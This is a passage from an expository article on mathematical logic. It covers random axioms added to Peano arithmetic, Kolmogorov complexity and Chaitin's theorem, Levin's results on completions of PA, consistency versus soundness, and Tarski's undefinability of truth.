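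With no check, the chance of consistency depends on the fraction u of random sentences that PA leaves undecided. The coin flip divides the remaining sentences evenly between theorems and refutable sentences, so PA refutes a fraction p = (1 − u)/2 of random sentences. The probability that ten random axioms are consistent is at most 0.95 if u is 0.99, 0.60 if u is 0.9, and 0.06 if u is 0.5. Weaver's "close to 1" therefore holds only if PA leaves almost every random sentence undecided.

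In *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC* (2009), the mathematician Timothy Chow asked on the list whether that idea could be made precise. Shipman suggested a definition: as sentences get longer, the fraction that PA decides should approach zero. He then explained that this is false for the usual ways of writing PA, because a fixed fraction of sentences begin with "0 = S0 and" and are therefore disprovable. In *Unsoundness?/Random Sentences* (2009), the logician Harvey Friedman called random sentences a reasonable research topic but said he had thought about it without getting any results.

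Later work confirmed that undecided sentences are common too. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (Monroe, 2023) shows that true but unprovable sentences make up at least some fixed fraction of all long sentences, if the notation writes numbers in binary. His examples are sentences stating that a particular string of digits has no short description. The fraction u depends on the notation and on how the program draws sentences, and it may be impossible to calculate. Barmpalias and colleagues report that when a universal computer runs on random bits, no program can compute the digits of the probability that the computer prints an undecided sentence of PA.

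Short sentences may behave differently from long ones. According to Mathematics and Computation, Friedman conjectured that PA proves all true sentences that are small enough. If PA decides every sentence that the program can draw, then u is 0 and PA refutes every false one. The chance that ten random axioms are consistent with PA is then the same as the chance that all ten are true, which is 1 in 1,024.

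### Whether the odds apply to set theory

Weaver made his remark about ten random axioms as part of an argument about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. He thought ZFC was probably consistent but probably proved some false statements of arithmetic. He argued that consistency is not surprising in a formal system, whereas soundness is a very special property that we should not expect without a particular reason.

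Chow (2009), in *paper announcements*, found it plausible that random consistent extensions of PA are unsound, but objected that ZFC is highly structured and did not come from a random process. He drew an analogy with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. An infinite random graph contains every finite graph, but you can't conclude that a particular infinite graph probably does too if it was not made at random.

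In *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, Weaver (2009) agreed that ZFC is structured and denied having said that it behaves like a random extension of PA. But he saw no reason to think that its structure made it sound, and because soundness is so rare, he thought ZFC was probably unsound. Chow replied that this conclusion follows only if ZFC is treated as a random system after all. He added that if we trust ZFC's consistency because nobody has found a contradiction, we have similar grounds to trust its soundness, because nobody has found a false theorem.

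Chow is right that the rarity of soundness among random theories does not give the probability that ZFC is sound. The odds of 1 in 1,024 apply to a program that picks its axioms by coin flips. We can infer little from them about axioms that people or programs choose for a reason, which need evidence of their own. Friedman suggested getting such evidence by proving statements of arithmetic using strong set theories, then seeing whether anyone can later prove them in PA or something weaker. He thought this was probably happening with Fermat's Last Theorem. The existing proof used assumptions slightly stronger than ZFC, and by 2009 Angus Macintyre had written a manuscript sketching a proof in PA.

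## What random choice can and cannot add to arithmetic

Coin flips are a poor way to choose between an undecided sentence and its negation, but they work much better when the axiom is about the flips themselves. A long series of flips almost certainly has no pattern. Arithmetic can express the claim that a particular series has no pattern, but PA cannot prove it if the series is long enough. In *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness* (2011), the computer scientist Richard Lipton suggested adding such claims to PA as axioms and asked what PA could then prove.

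### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x of 0s and 1s, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, prints x and halts. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A program that prints a string without any pattern must contain almost the whole string, so the string's complexity is close to its length. The exact value depends on the programming language, so mathematicians pick one that no other language improves on by more than a fixed number of bits.

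Most strings are nearly incompressible. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, fewer than one in 2ᶜ of them has complexity below n − c. With c = 10, more than 99.9% of strings cannot be compressed by more than 10 bits.

The sentence "C(x) ≥ m" means that no program shorter than m bits prints x and halts, so it is Π1. PA therefore refutes it if it is false, but may be unable to prove it if it is true.

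### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that there is a number L such that PA proves no sentence of the form "C(x) > k" with k greater than L, where C(x) is the complexity of a string x.

The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to a librarian named Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" seems to define that integer in ten words. Chaitin replaced "definable" with "printable by a short program". Consider a program that lists PA's theorems until it finds one of the form "C(x) > k", then prints x and halts. It contains the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits, and the rest of its code is the same for every k. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and k = 20,000, the whole program takes about 10,015 bits. If PA proved that some string had complexity above 20,000, this program would print such a string, so the string's complexity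 would be at most about 10,015 and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA never proves falsehoods, so it cannot prove that any string has complexity above 20,000.

In this example, PA cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above 20,000, although nearly all 30,000-bit strings do. The same argument works for any consistent theory that contains Q, with a limit that depends on the size of the program that lists its theorems. A self-modifying program that adds axioms by a rule therefore cannot raise the limit much beyond the length of its own code.

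*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) describes another proof, which uses a single program p. For every program q, PA stays consistent if we add an axiom stating that p behaves exactly like q. In fact p never halts, but PA cannot prove that, and for any given string, it cannot rule out that p prints it. So PA cannot prove that any string has a complexity greater than the length of p.

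### Axioms from coin flips

To use Lipton's method, a program flips a coin n times, records the result as a string r, and adds an axiom such as

C(r) ≥ n − 1000.

The axiom is false only if a program can shorten r by more than 1,000 bits. The chance of this is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Even with a million such axioms, the chance that any is false is less than 1 in 10²⁹⁵. If n is large enough, PA cannot prove the axiom, whatever the flips produce. With a limit of 20,000, for example, 30,000 flips are enough.

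A false axiom here would make the new theory inconsistent, because PA would refute it. This is why Lipton insists on real randomness. An ordinary random-number generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a 30,000-bit string that looks patternless, but the generator and its seed together form a short program for that string. The axiom would therefore be false, and the self-modifying program would eventually be able to prove anything.

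Lipton also showed how to add an axiom for every length n. The allowance of 1,000 bits becomes 2 log₂ n + c bits, so the chance of a false axiom at length n is at most 1/(2ᶜn²). These chances add up to less than 2/2ᶜ over all lengths, or less than 1 in 500 if c is 10. By Chaitin's theorem, no program without coin flips can list such a set of axioms if they are all true. The earlier argument that a program and its rule for adding axioms amount to a single theory therefore does not apply to this set.

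Lipton did not know how strong the resulting theory would be. It might prove only that certain strings are complex, or it might prove something of general interest, such as Con(PA). He reported that the mathematician Cristian Calude expected it to prove only the complexity of strings. Alexander Shen, who had raised the same idea in a talk in 2006, confirmed Calude's guess in a reply under Lipton's post within a day, and then wrote up the argument.

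### A budget for errors

Bienvenu and colleagues, who include Shen, study a more general procedure in which the axioms need not mention complexity. The program begins with PA and an error budget ε, the largest chance of a mistake that it will accept. It then repeats these steps:

1. Prove, in the current theory, that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a property R.
2. Pick a member a of the set at random.
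3. Add the axiom "a has property R", and subtract δ from the budget.

The program may not make a choice that uses more than the remaining budget. For Lipton's axioms, the set contains all n-bit strings, and R is the property of having complexity at least n − 1000. Each axiom uses up 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a budget of 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ allows 1,024 of them.

Their Theorem 1 states that the chance of ending with a theory that proves any false sentence is at most ε. It is tempting to prove this by adding up the costs, but the program may use one random axiom to decide what to try next, so different runs risk different mistakes. Bienvenu and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the procedure. Suppose the budget is ε and the next choice costs δ. The choice goes wrong with a chance of at most δ. If it goes well, the remaining budget, ε − δ, limits the chance of a later mistake. The total chance of a mistake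 is at most

δ + (1 − δ)(ε − δ) = ε − δ(ε − δ) ≤ ε.

The procedure is safe because the program proves how rare bad choices are before it chooses. A program that adds sentences without checking them has no such protection.

### Why the axioms settle no particular question

This safety limits what the procedure can prove. By Theorem 3 of the same paper, if a sentence F is chosen before the coin flips and the procedure has a chance greater than ε of proving it, then PA proves F without any new axioms.

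For example, suppose the program flips three coins, which gives eight possible strings, and PA proves that at most one of them lacks property R. The budget is 1/8. Suppose also that R(010) and R(110) each imply F. Since at most one string lacks R, PA proves that at least one of these two has it, and so PA can prove F without any coin flips.

Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, gives the general argument for a single random axiom:

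1. PA proves that at most a fraction ε of the n-bit strings lack R.
2. Let x₁, …, xₜ be all the strings for which PA with the axiom R(xᵢ) proves F. PA alone then proves R(xᵢ) → F for each of them.
3. PA therefore proves that if R(x₁) or R(x₂) or … or R(xₜ), then F.
4. Suppose these strings make up more than a fraction ε of all n-bit strings. By step 1 they cannot all lack R, and PA proves this too, so it proves the "or" statement in step 3.
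5. PA therefore proves F.

If PA does not prove F, at most a fraction ε of the possible flips lead to a proof of F. For several random axioms, Bienvenu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the last choice, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first.

So one of Lipton's axioms with an allowance of 1,000 bits has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of proving Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem, or any other sentence that PA leaves undecided and someone names in advance. For his infinite set of axioms, the chance is at most the set's error bound, because any one proof uses only finitely many axioms. This doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem. The procedure almost always proves something new, namely that the string r is complex, but r is different on every run and nobody named that statement in advance.

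The bound in Theorem 3 is exact. Suppose a program flips a coin and adds Con(PA) for heads and ¬Con(PA) for tails. PA proves that exactly one of these axioms is false, so the risk of adding a false axiom is 1/2. The chance of adding Con(PA) is also 1/2, the highest the theorem allows for that risk. To have a good chance of settling a chosen question, the program has to accept an equally large risk of error.

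### Shorter proofs

Random axioms may still be useful for proving statements that PA can already prove. Shen's argument turns a proof with random axioms into an ordinary one, but it requires a separate proof of F for each of the strings x₁, …, xₜ, and the number of strings can grow exponentially with n. Theorem 4 suggests that no method avoids this growth in every case.

The theorem involves two classes of problems, NP and PSPACE. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Short", "quickly" and "modest" mean growing no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question.) Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is deciding whether a formula such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ"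 is true, where each variable is either true or false. Checking every case takes only a modest amount of memory, but the number of cases doubles with each variable, and nobody knows how to give short certificates for all the true formulas.

With random axioms, every true formula of this kind has a short proof. A standard method translates the formula into a claim about a polynomial P over a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime. P has a short definition, but multiplying it out would take too long. The proof simply writes down the coefficients of a polynomial P′ and checks that the formula is true if P and P′ are equal. Then the program picks a random element r of the field and adds the axiom

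if P(r) = P′(r), then P and P′ are the same polynomial.

Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 elements. In a field with 1,000,003 elements, the axiom is therefore false for at most 10 choices of r, so it uses about 1/100,000 of a unit of budget. The program still has to prove that P(r) = P′(r), but this is a simpler claim of the same kind, so the program can repeat the method until only a direct calculation remains.

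The method comes from interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier who asks random questions. Interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem mentioned in *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026). If every proof with random axioms could be replaced by an ordinary proof at most polynomially longer, the ordinary proofs would serve as certificates for PSPACE problems, and NP would equal PSPACE.

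Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case random axioms make some proofs much shorter. The question still appears to be open, even though AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The more famous question of whether P, the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, equals NP was also open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

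### The complexity axioms that coin flips miss

Taken together, facts about complexity are strong axioms. Theorem 5 of Bienvenu and colleagues states that PA with *every* true sentence of the form "C(x) > n" proves every true Π1 sentence, including Con(PA) and the consistency of every consistent theory.

The proof uses complexities to test whether programs halt. For any number N, a program can run all short programs in parallel and record in a table, for each string of up to N bits, the length of the shortest program that has printed it so far. These lengths can only decrease, and after some number of steps B they are all correct. Normally there is no way to tell when that has happened, but if the true complexities are axioms, PA can prove the value of B by comparing the table with them.

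Take any program p that is a little shorter than N bits. If p has not halted after B steps, it never will. If it halted later, we could run p until it halts, update the table for the same number of steps, and use the table, which would then be correct, to find and print an N-bit string of complexity at least N. These instructions add only a few bits to p, so a program shorter than N bits would print a string of complexity at least N, which is impossible.

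PA can prove all of this, so it can prove that p never halts by working through the first B steps of p's run and verifying that p has not halted by then. Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the statement that a program searching for a counterexample to it never halts. With the complexities of longer and longer strings as axioms, PA can therefore prove every true Π1 sentence.

One well-chosen string of each length is enough. Let rₙ be the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, that has complexity at least n. Every earlier n-bit string has a program shorter than n bits, so one can run programs of that size until all of those strings have appeared. The number of steps this takes can serve as B. The single axiom C(rₙ) ≥ n then lets PA prove that each non-halting program of at most n − c bits never halts, where c is a constant.

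Other strings of the same length may be equally complex but far less useful. Let F be any sentence that PA does not prove. Bienvenu and colleagues show that one can select at least 99.9% of the strings of every length n, add an axiom for each saying that its complexity is at least n − 10, and still not be able to prove F. These axioms are all true, because a false one would make the theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves F. The proof again uses Shen's "or" argument. PA proves that at least 99.9% of the strings of each length n have complexity at least n − 10. If every selection of that size led to a proof of F, those proofs could be combined into a proof of F in PA, without determining which selection was correct.

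The axiom about rₙ is useful because it tells us which string comes first, and coin flips produce that string with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. The exact bound also matters. If we replace C(rₙ) ≥ n with C(rₙ) ≥ n − c log n, then for a suitable constant c the axioms for all n together no longer prove every true Π1 sentence. If we instead add an axiom for every string, PA still proves all true Π1 sentences even when each axiom gives only half of the string's true complexity.

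### Whether coin flips could complete PA

The error budget keeps random axioms true. A weaker requirement is that a program's answers be consistent. A *completion* of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes PA's theorems and contains either A or ¬A for every sentence A. The set of all true sentences is one completion, and there are infinitely many others, all containing false sentences. By the first incompleteness theorem, no program can list the sentences of any completion.

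This does not yet rule out a program that can flip coins. Levin (2013) points out in *Forbidden Information* that no program can produce long incompressible strings either, but rolling dice does so easily. When a task has many acceptable solutions, random choice may find one even though no fixed procedure can.

Random choice can complete some theories that a program could not complete without it. Levin notes that one can construct an artificial theory of this kind, which random choices complete with a probability of 99%. The program works through a list of pairs of axioms and chooses one axiom from each pair at random.

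A theory about the digits of a single infinite string s can have this property. Its basic sentences are "digit 1 is a 1", "digit 2 is a 1" and so on, and it can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Its axioms forbid patterns. Whenever some program prints a finite string at least 7 bits longer than the program itself, there is an axiom stating that s does not begin with that string. (The programs are in a language where no program is the beginning of another.)

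No program can list a completion of this theory. A completion fixes every digit of s, so a program that listed one could be adapted to print as many digits of s as we like. With enough digits, the adapted program would be more than 7 bits shorter than its output, which contradicts the axioms.

If coin flips decide each digit of s, the chance of breaking an axiom is small. Each m-bit program rules out at most one beginning for s, and that beginning has at least m + 7 digits, so the flips match it with a chance of at most 2⁻ᵐ/128. The chance that a series of coin flips begins with the program's code is 2⁻ᵐ. Since no program is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most 1 over all programs. The chance that the flips break at least one axiom is therefore at most 1/128, so they give a completion more than 99% of the time.

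PA is different, and Levin cites two results that together show this. Frank Stephan proved in 2006 that if a program can compute a completion of PA from a *Martin-Löf random* sequence, then some program can also use that sequence to solve the halting problem, which is to determine which programs halt. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test in a large class of pattern tests that programs can carry out, as an endless series of fair coin flips does with probability 1. So if coin flips had some chance of completing PA, they would have the same chance of solving the halting problem.

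Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro had ruled that out in 1956. They showed that if a program with a coin has any positive chance of computing one particular infinite sequence, then a program without a coin can compute it too. This works because after some series of flips, the chance of success exceeds one half. A program with those flips written into it can find each digit by a majority vote over all the ways the later flips could fall. Since no program solves the halting problem, the chance that coin flips complete PA is zero.

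### A program that contradicts the coin flips

Levin's own proof is more direct and shows how quickly the chance shrinks. In a simplified version, a single program, M, uses coin flips to try to produce a completion of PA. Knowing M's code, we can write a program P that takes a number from 0 to 1,023 and, if it halts, prints 0 or 1. For each of these 1,024 inputs x, a completion must contain either "P prints 1 on input x" or its negation.

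Given x, P first works out its answers for all smaller numbers. It then simulates M on all possible series of flips and ignores those where M gets any of the earlier answers wrong. Among the rest, it adds up the chance that M accepts "P prints 1 on input x", and separately the chance that M accepts the negation. As soon as one total exceeds 1/1,024, P makes the corresponding statement false and halts.

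PA proves what P prints, because P's run is a finite calculation. So each time P answers, it makes M's prediction inconsistent with PA on flips with a total chance of more than 1/1,024. This cannot happen for all 1,024 numbers, since the chances would add up to more than 1. P must therefore wait forever at some number, so neither total ever exceeds 1/1,024 there. M therefore answers all 1,024 questions consistently with a chance of at most 2/1,024, or 1 in 512.

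With 2ⁿ questions instead of 1,024, the chance is at most 2/2ⁿ, which we can make as small as we like by increasing n. PA can describe a program that simulates M and contradicts it, but the theory about the string s cannot. A program can still decide one Rosser sentence after another by coin flip without ever contradicting itself, as long as it does not try to answer every question.

Levin's result did not answer Lipton's question because, as Paul Beame noted in the comments on Lipton's post, random axioms might fail to complete PA and still prove Con(PA). Shen's argument rules this out, but only for axioms within a small error budget. *Attempts to work around Goedel’s theorem by using randomness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accordingly describes Levin's result as weaker but more general.

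### Completions from other sources

A completion might also come from a source other than a program that makes random choices. Gödel hoped that people could keep finding new axioms evident until they had answered every question, and he did not think they would choose those axioms at random. Stephan's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to random sequences. We also cannot argue that every completion would reveal a particular uncomputable sequence, such as the list of halting programs, because a program can compute a sequence from *every* completion only if it can compute that sequence with no help.

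Levin found something else that all completions have in common. The *mutual information* of two strings a and b is

I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity for a language in which no program is the beginning of another. It measures how many bits we save by describing the two strings together. If a and b are copies of the same 1,000 random digits, they share about 1,000 bits. If they come from separate coin flips, they almost certainly share very few.

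Mutual information obeys a conservation law. No calculation on a string a can increase its information about another string b by more than a small constant. Random coin flips can, but the chance of gaining k bits is about 2⁻ᵏ, or about 1 in 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

Levin's theorem uses a number ρ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a universal computer halts when its program consists of coin flips. A program can approach this probability from below by adding up the chances of the programs that have halted so far, but it cannot compute how close the total is. The first n digits of ρ determine which programs of up to n bits halt.

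According to the theorem, any set of answers that is consistent with PA and covers all n-bit questions contains nearly n bits of information about the first digits of ρ. A completion of PA therefore has infinite mutual information with ρ, whether it comes from coin flips, human insight or anything else. Levin compares ρ to a password because nobody can guess more than a little of it.

The information need not be easy to extract. Andrei Muchnik pointed out that no program can compute ρ from every completion, which seems odd if each completion contains almost all the information about ρ. Levin's explanation is that one also needs to know the complexity of the answers, a fairly small number that no program can compute from the answers alone.

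### The Independence Postulate

By Levin's theorem, a completion of arithmetic must contain information about ρ. Together with the conservation law, this implies that no combination of calculation and random choice has a realistic chance of producing a completion from scratch. The theorem does not rule out a physical object that already contains the information, or an unknown process that creates it.

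To exclude those, Levin adds a separate assumption, the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose a mathematical statement of n bits defines one sequence, and instructions of k bits can locate another in the physical world. Under the postulate, the two sequences share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. For example, if a definition of ρ takes 1,000 bits and directions to a certain library take another 1,000, then the library's entire contents hold fewer than 2,000 + c bits of information about ρ. The library therefore could not hold consistent answers to all questions of a length much greater than that.

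Levin presents this as a stronger relative of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that no physical procedure can compute what programs cannot. That thesis doesn't restrict what a finite library can contain, because for any finite text there is a program that prints it, if only by containing the text.

Levin says nobody can prove the postulate. He compares it to the principle that no engine can draw power from heat at a uniform temperature. He argues for it inductively. Science explains complicated processes in terms of simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and neither kind increases information about a chosen mathematical sequence. A process that did so would have to be elementary, with no explanation in terms of simpler ones. Levin concedes that he cannot rule out such a process.

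If the postulate is true, Gödel's hope fails, and so does any plan to rely on a teacher who can answer every question of arithmetic. A teacher could still supply valuable axioms, because the postulate limits only the amount of information. For example, a program needs only one bit of advice to choose between the short sentence Con(PA) and its negation. The axiom C(rₙ) ≥ n, however, contains about n bits of information about which programs halt, so for large n the postulate implies that no easily located book or machine contains it.

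## Why a consistent set of axioms can still be false

A program that guesses its one bit of advice about Con(PA) wrongly adds ¬Con(PA), the false sentence that PA is inconsistent. Lucas had mentioned this danger, that a machine might accept the wrong one of two undecided sentences. The result is the theory

T = PA + ¬Con(PA).

T is consistent, but it proves a falsehood. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, calls it the "self-hating theory".

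### A theory that proves its own inconsistency

Yan Sheng, in *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*, explains how T can be consistent and still prove that it is not.

1. T is consistent if PA is, because a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA).
2. Every axiom of PA is also an axiom of T, so any proof of 0 = 1 in PA is also a proof of 0 = 1 in T. PA can prove this, which means that it proves ¬Con(PA) → ¬Con(T). Since ¬Con(PA) is an axiom of T, T proves ¬Con(T).

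It follows that adding Con(T) to T as an axiom produces an inconsistent theory, even though T is consistent and Con(T) is therefore true.

If a program starts from PA and repeatedly adds the consistency statement of its current theory as an axiom, every step is safe because the theory stays sound. The same rule starting from T produces a contradiction at the first step.

Someone who doubts that PA is consistent may not find T a convincing example. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, suggested using Q instead of PA. The argument then needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that logicians generally treat as the standard for reasoning about finite objects.

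### The proof that nobody can write down

T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number n, T also proves that n does not code such a proof, because checking n is a finite calculation. These theorems don't contradict each other, since T never proves that the code is one of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent theory has a *model*, a structure in which all its axioms hold. The numbers with Augustus Caesar added were a model of Q. A model of T contains the ordinary numbers and some extra objects, and one of these, X, codes the "proof" of 0 = 1.

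In Aaronson's example, the axioms imply that X is greater than 10^500,000, because we could check all the smaller numbers and find that none works. They likewise imply that X is greater than any other ordinary number we name. X + 1 and X − 1 also exist, and if we keep subtracting 1 from X, we never reach an ordinary number. The "proof" that X encodes is longer than any string of symbols anyone could write, so it is not a proof.

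Induction does not exclude X, because PA has induction only for properties that a formula can express, and no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in this model. Zero is ordinary, and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary, so if such a formula existed, induction would show that every number in the model is ordinary, but the model contains others.

### What the false axiom costs an agent

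Suppose an agent that reasons in T searches for a contradiction in PA and plans to back up its files when the search halts. T proves that the search halts, and therefore that the agent will back up its files. In fact the search runs forever, so the agent never backs them up.

The agent cannot discover this mistake by watching the search. For each number n, T correctly proves that the search is still running after n steps, so however long the agent watches, it sees what T predicts. T is wrong only in proving that the search eventually ends, and no finite number of steps can rule that out.

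The false axiom also makes T unreliable about what other theories prove. The axiom implies that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves "PA proves A" for every sentence A. Suppose an agent installs a patch only if PA proves the patch safe. This works if the agent has to find an actual PA proof. If the agent also accepts a proof in T that a PA proof exists, it will approve every patch, including one that erases its backups.

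However, if T itself proves that a patch will never erase the backups, the patch never will. This is because some kinds of theorem are true whenever a consistent theory containing Q proves them, even if some of the theory's axioms are false.

### How much truth each condition guarantees

"This patch never erases the backups" is a Π1 sentence. A consistent theory that contains Q cannot prove a false Π1 sentence, because it refutes every one. An inconsistent theory proves every falsehood, including the false Π1 sentences. A theory that contains Q is therefore consistent exactly when all its Π1 theorems are true, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) shows.

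This explains why David Hilbert thought a consistency proof would be enough to justify abstract mathematics. Critics complained that statements about infinite objects had no clear meaning. According to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, Hilbert's idea was that such statements need no meaning as long as their concrete consequences are true. If those consequences are the Π1 sentences, consistency guarantees their truth. Hilbert wanted to prove their truth by finite reasoning alone, but *How to Say Things with Formalisms* points out that their truth implies consistency, and that a consistent theory that includes finite reasoning cannot prove its own consistency.

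A consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences, as T does when it proves that the search halts. To rule this out, the theory must be 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory that contains Q is also right whenever it proves that a program halts on every input, because it can then prove that the program halts on each particular input, and each of these theorems is Σ1 and therefore true.

"This program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, which means it has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", followed by a mechanical check. Goodstein's theorem is also Π2. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y…", and each higher level adds one more alternation of "for every" and "there is".

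An agent can sometimes avoid the need for 1-consistency by requiring proof that a program halts by a deadline. A finite calculation settles whether a program halts within a billion steps, so a consistent theory that contains Q never proves a false answer. "For every n, the program halts on input n within n² steps" is a Π1 sentence, so such a theory proves it only if it is true. T proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, but it cannot prove that the search halts within any particular number of steps.

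Gödel's original proof of the first theorem assumed a stronger condition, *ω-consistency*. A theory violates this condition if, for some formula A(x), it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but also proves that A(x) fails for some x. T does this when A(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

Gödel described ω-consistency as much weaker than soundness, but did not show why. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, works out how much truth it guarantees. Every Π3 theorem of an ω-consistent theory is true, but a Σ3 theorem may be false. The counterexample, which goes back to Georg Kreisel in 1955, is a Σ3 sentence K for which

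PA proves: K ↔ "PA with K added is not ω-consistent".

To see that K is false, we need the fact that adding a true Σ3 sentence S to an ω-consistent theory keeps it ω-consistent.

1. For any sentence, an ω-consistent theory stays ω-consistent when we add either the sentence or its negation (and sometimes either will do).
2. If S is true, there is a number k such that a certain Σ1 sentence B(k, n) is true for every n. The theory proves each of these sentences, because it proves every true Σ1 sentence.
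3. But ¬S implies that B(k, n) fails for some n. Adding ¬S would therefore destroy ω-consistency, so adding S must preserve it.

If K were true, then PA with K added would be ω-consistent by this argument. But the truth of K would also mean that PA with K added is not ω-consistent, so K is false. Because K is false, PA with K added is ω-consistent. PA with ¬K added is sound, so it is ω-consistent as well. A program that could somehow test for ω-consistency would therefore still have no way to choose between K and ¬K.

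| Condition on a theory that contains PA | Theorems that must be true | A claim that an agent can then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Π1 | This patch never erases the backups |
| 1-consistent | Π2, including all Σ1 | This program halts on every input |
| ω-consistent | Π3, including all Σ2 | On every input, the program's answer eventually stops changing |
| Sound | All arithmetical theorems | Any theorem of arithmetic |

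A theory can be unsound even if all its theorems up to a given finite level of complexity are true. For any m, Salehi describes a theory whose Σm theorems are all true but which is ω-inconsistent, so it proves a false sentence at some higher level.

ω-consistency has another drawback for a program that keeps adding axioms. If a theory is consistent at every stage, all the axioms together are consistent too, but Salehi shows that this can fail for ω-consistency. His example starts with PA and K and adds sentences one at a time, keeping the theory ω-consistent, until every sentence is decided. The set of all true sentences is the only complete theory that is ω-consistent, and K is false, so the combined theory is not ω-consistent. (No program could carry out this particular series of additions, because the result is complete.)

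### Why a program cannot test for truth

A program would never add a false axiom if it could check whether each candidate is true. Alfred Tarski's theorem rules this out:

*No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic.*

Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). By the lemma about self-reference, there is a sentence L for which

PA proves: L ↔ ¬True(L).

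PA is sound, so this equivalence is true. L is therefore true exactly when True(L) is false. But by assumption, True(L) is false exactly when L is not true. So L is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible.

If a program printed "yes" for the true sentences and for no others, then "the program prints 'yes' for sentence x" would be such a formula, so no such program exists. The theorem also implies that no device that solves the halting problem could do this, because a formula of arithmetic can describe that device's answers too.

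According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel discovered before Tarski that no formula of arithmetic can define which arithmetic sentences are true. He was trying to prove in arithmetic that a stronger theory was consistent. Since a formula can define which sentences a theory proves, the provable sentences and the true ones must differ, and this led him to a first version of incompleteness. Many philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth, so he looked for a proof that avoided it and used ω-consistency, a condition on proofs alone.

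Although no formula defines truth for all sentences, there is one for each level. We can construct these *partial truth definitions* step by step:

- A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when Q proves it, so "Q proves x" defines truth for Σ1 sentences.
- A Π1 sentence is true exactly when Q does not refute it.
- A Σ2 sentence states that there is a number k for which some Π1 sentence B(k) is true. It is therefore true exactly when there is a k such that Q does not refute B(k).

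Each further level adds another "for every" or "there is" to the definition. A single definition for all levels would seem to need infinitely many of these phrases, as *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) explains, but every formula is finite.

A partial truth definition expresses that a sentence is true, but it does not give a way to find out whether the sentence is true. No search confirms every true Π1 sentence, and at higher levels no search refutes every false sentence either.

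Proving that a sentence is true is no easier than proving the sentence itself. *Satisfaction classes in nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic* states that if Tr is the truth definition for some level, PA proves Tr(A) ↔ A for every sentence A of that level. So if PA can't decide a candidate axiom, it can't decide whether that axiom is true either.

According to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), PA can even prove that each of its own axioms is true, using the truth definition for that axiom's level. But PA has induction axioms at every level, and no single definition covers them all. So PA cannot combine these proofs into one proof that all its axioms are true, from which its consistency would follow.

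Set theory has a richer language than arithmetic and can define truth for arithmetic, but it cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic either, and a program that uses it has to trust its axioms. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) presents Azriel Levy's result that set theory can define truth for its own sentences at each level of complexity, but no formula of set theory defines truth for all of them.

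### A false axiom that does no harm to arithmetic

A false axiom is not necessarily dangerous. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, even though both sets are infinite. The *continuum hypothesis* (CH) says that no set of real numbers has a size between these two. If the axioms of ZFC are consistent, they cannot refute CH, as Gödel showed in 1939, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

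If CH is either true or false, one of the theories ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH has a false axiom. Yet both prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as ZFC. For ZFC + CH, this follows from Gödel's method. Starting with ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, he described a collection of sets called L, which is built in stages. Each new stage contains only the sets that a formula can define from the previous one.

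1. ZF proves that all the axioms of ZFC, and also CH, hold in L.
2. L contains the same natural numbers as the full universe of sets, with the same addition and multiplication. A sentence of arithmetic is therefore true in L exactly when it is true in the full universe, and ZF proves this too.
3. Suppose ZFC + CH proves a sentence A of arithmetic. By step 1, ZF proves that A is true in L. By step 2, ZF proves A.

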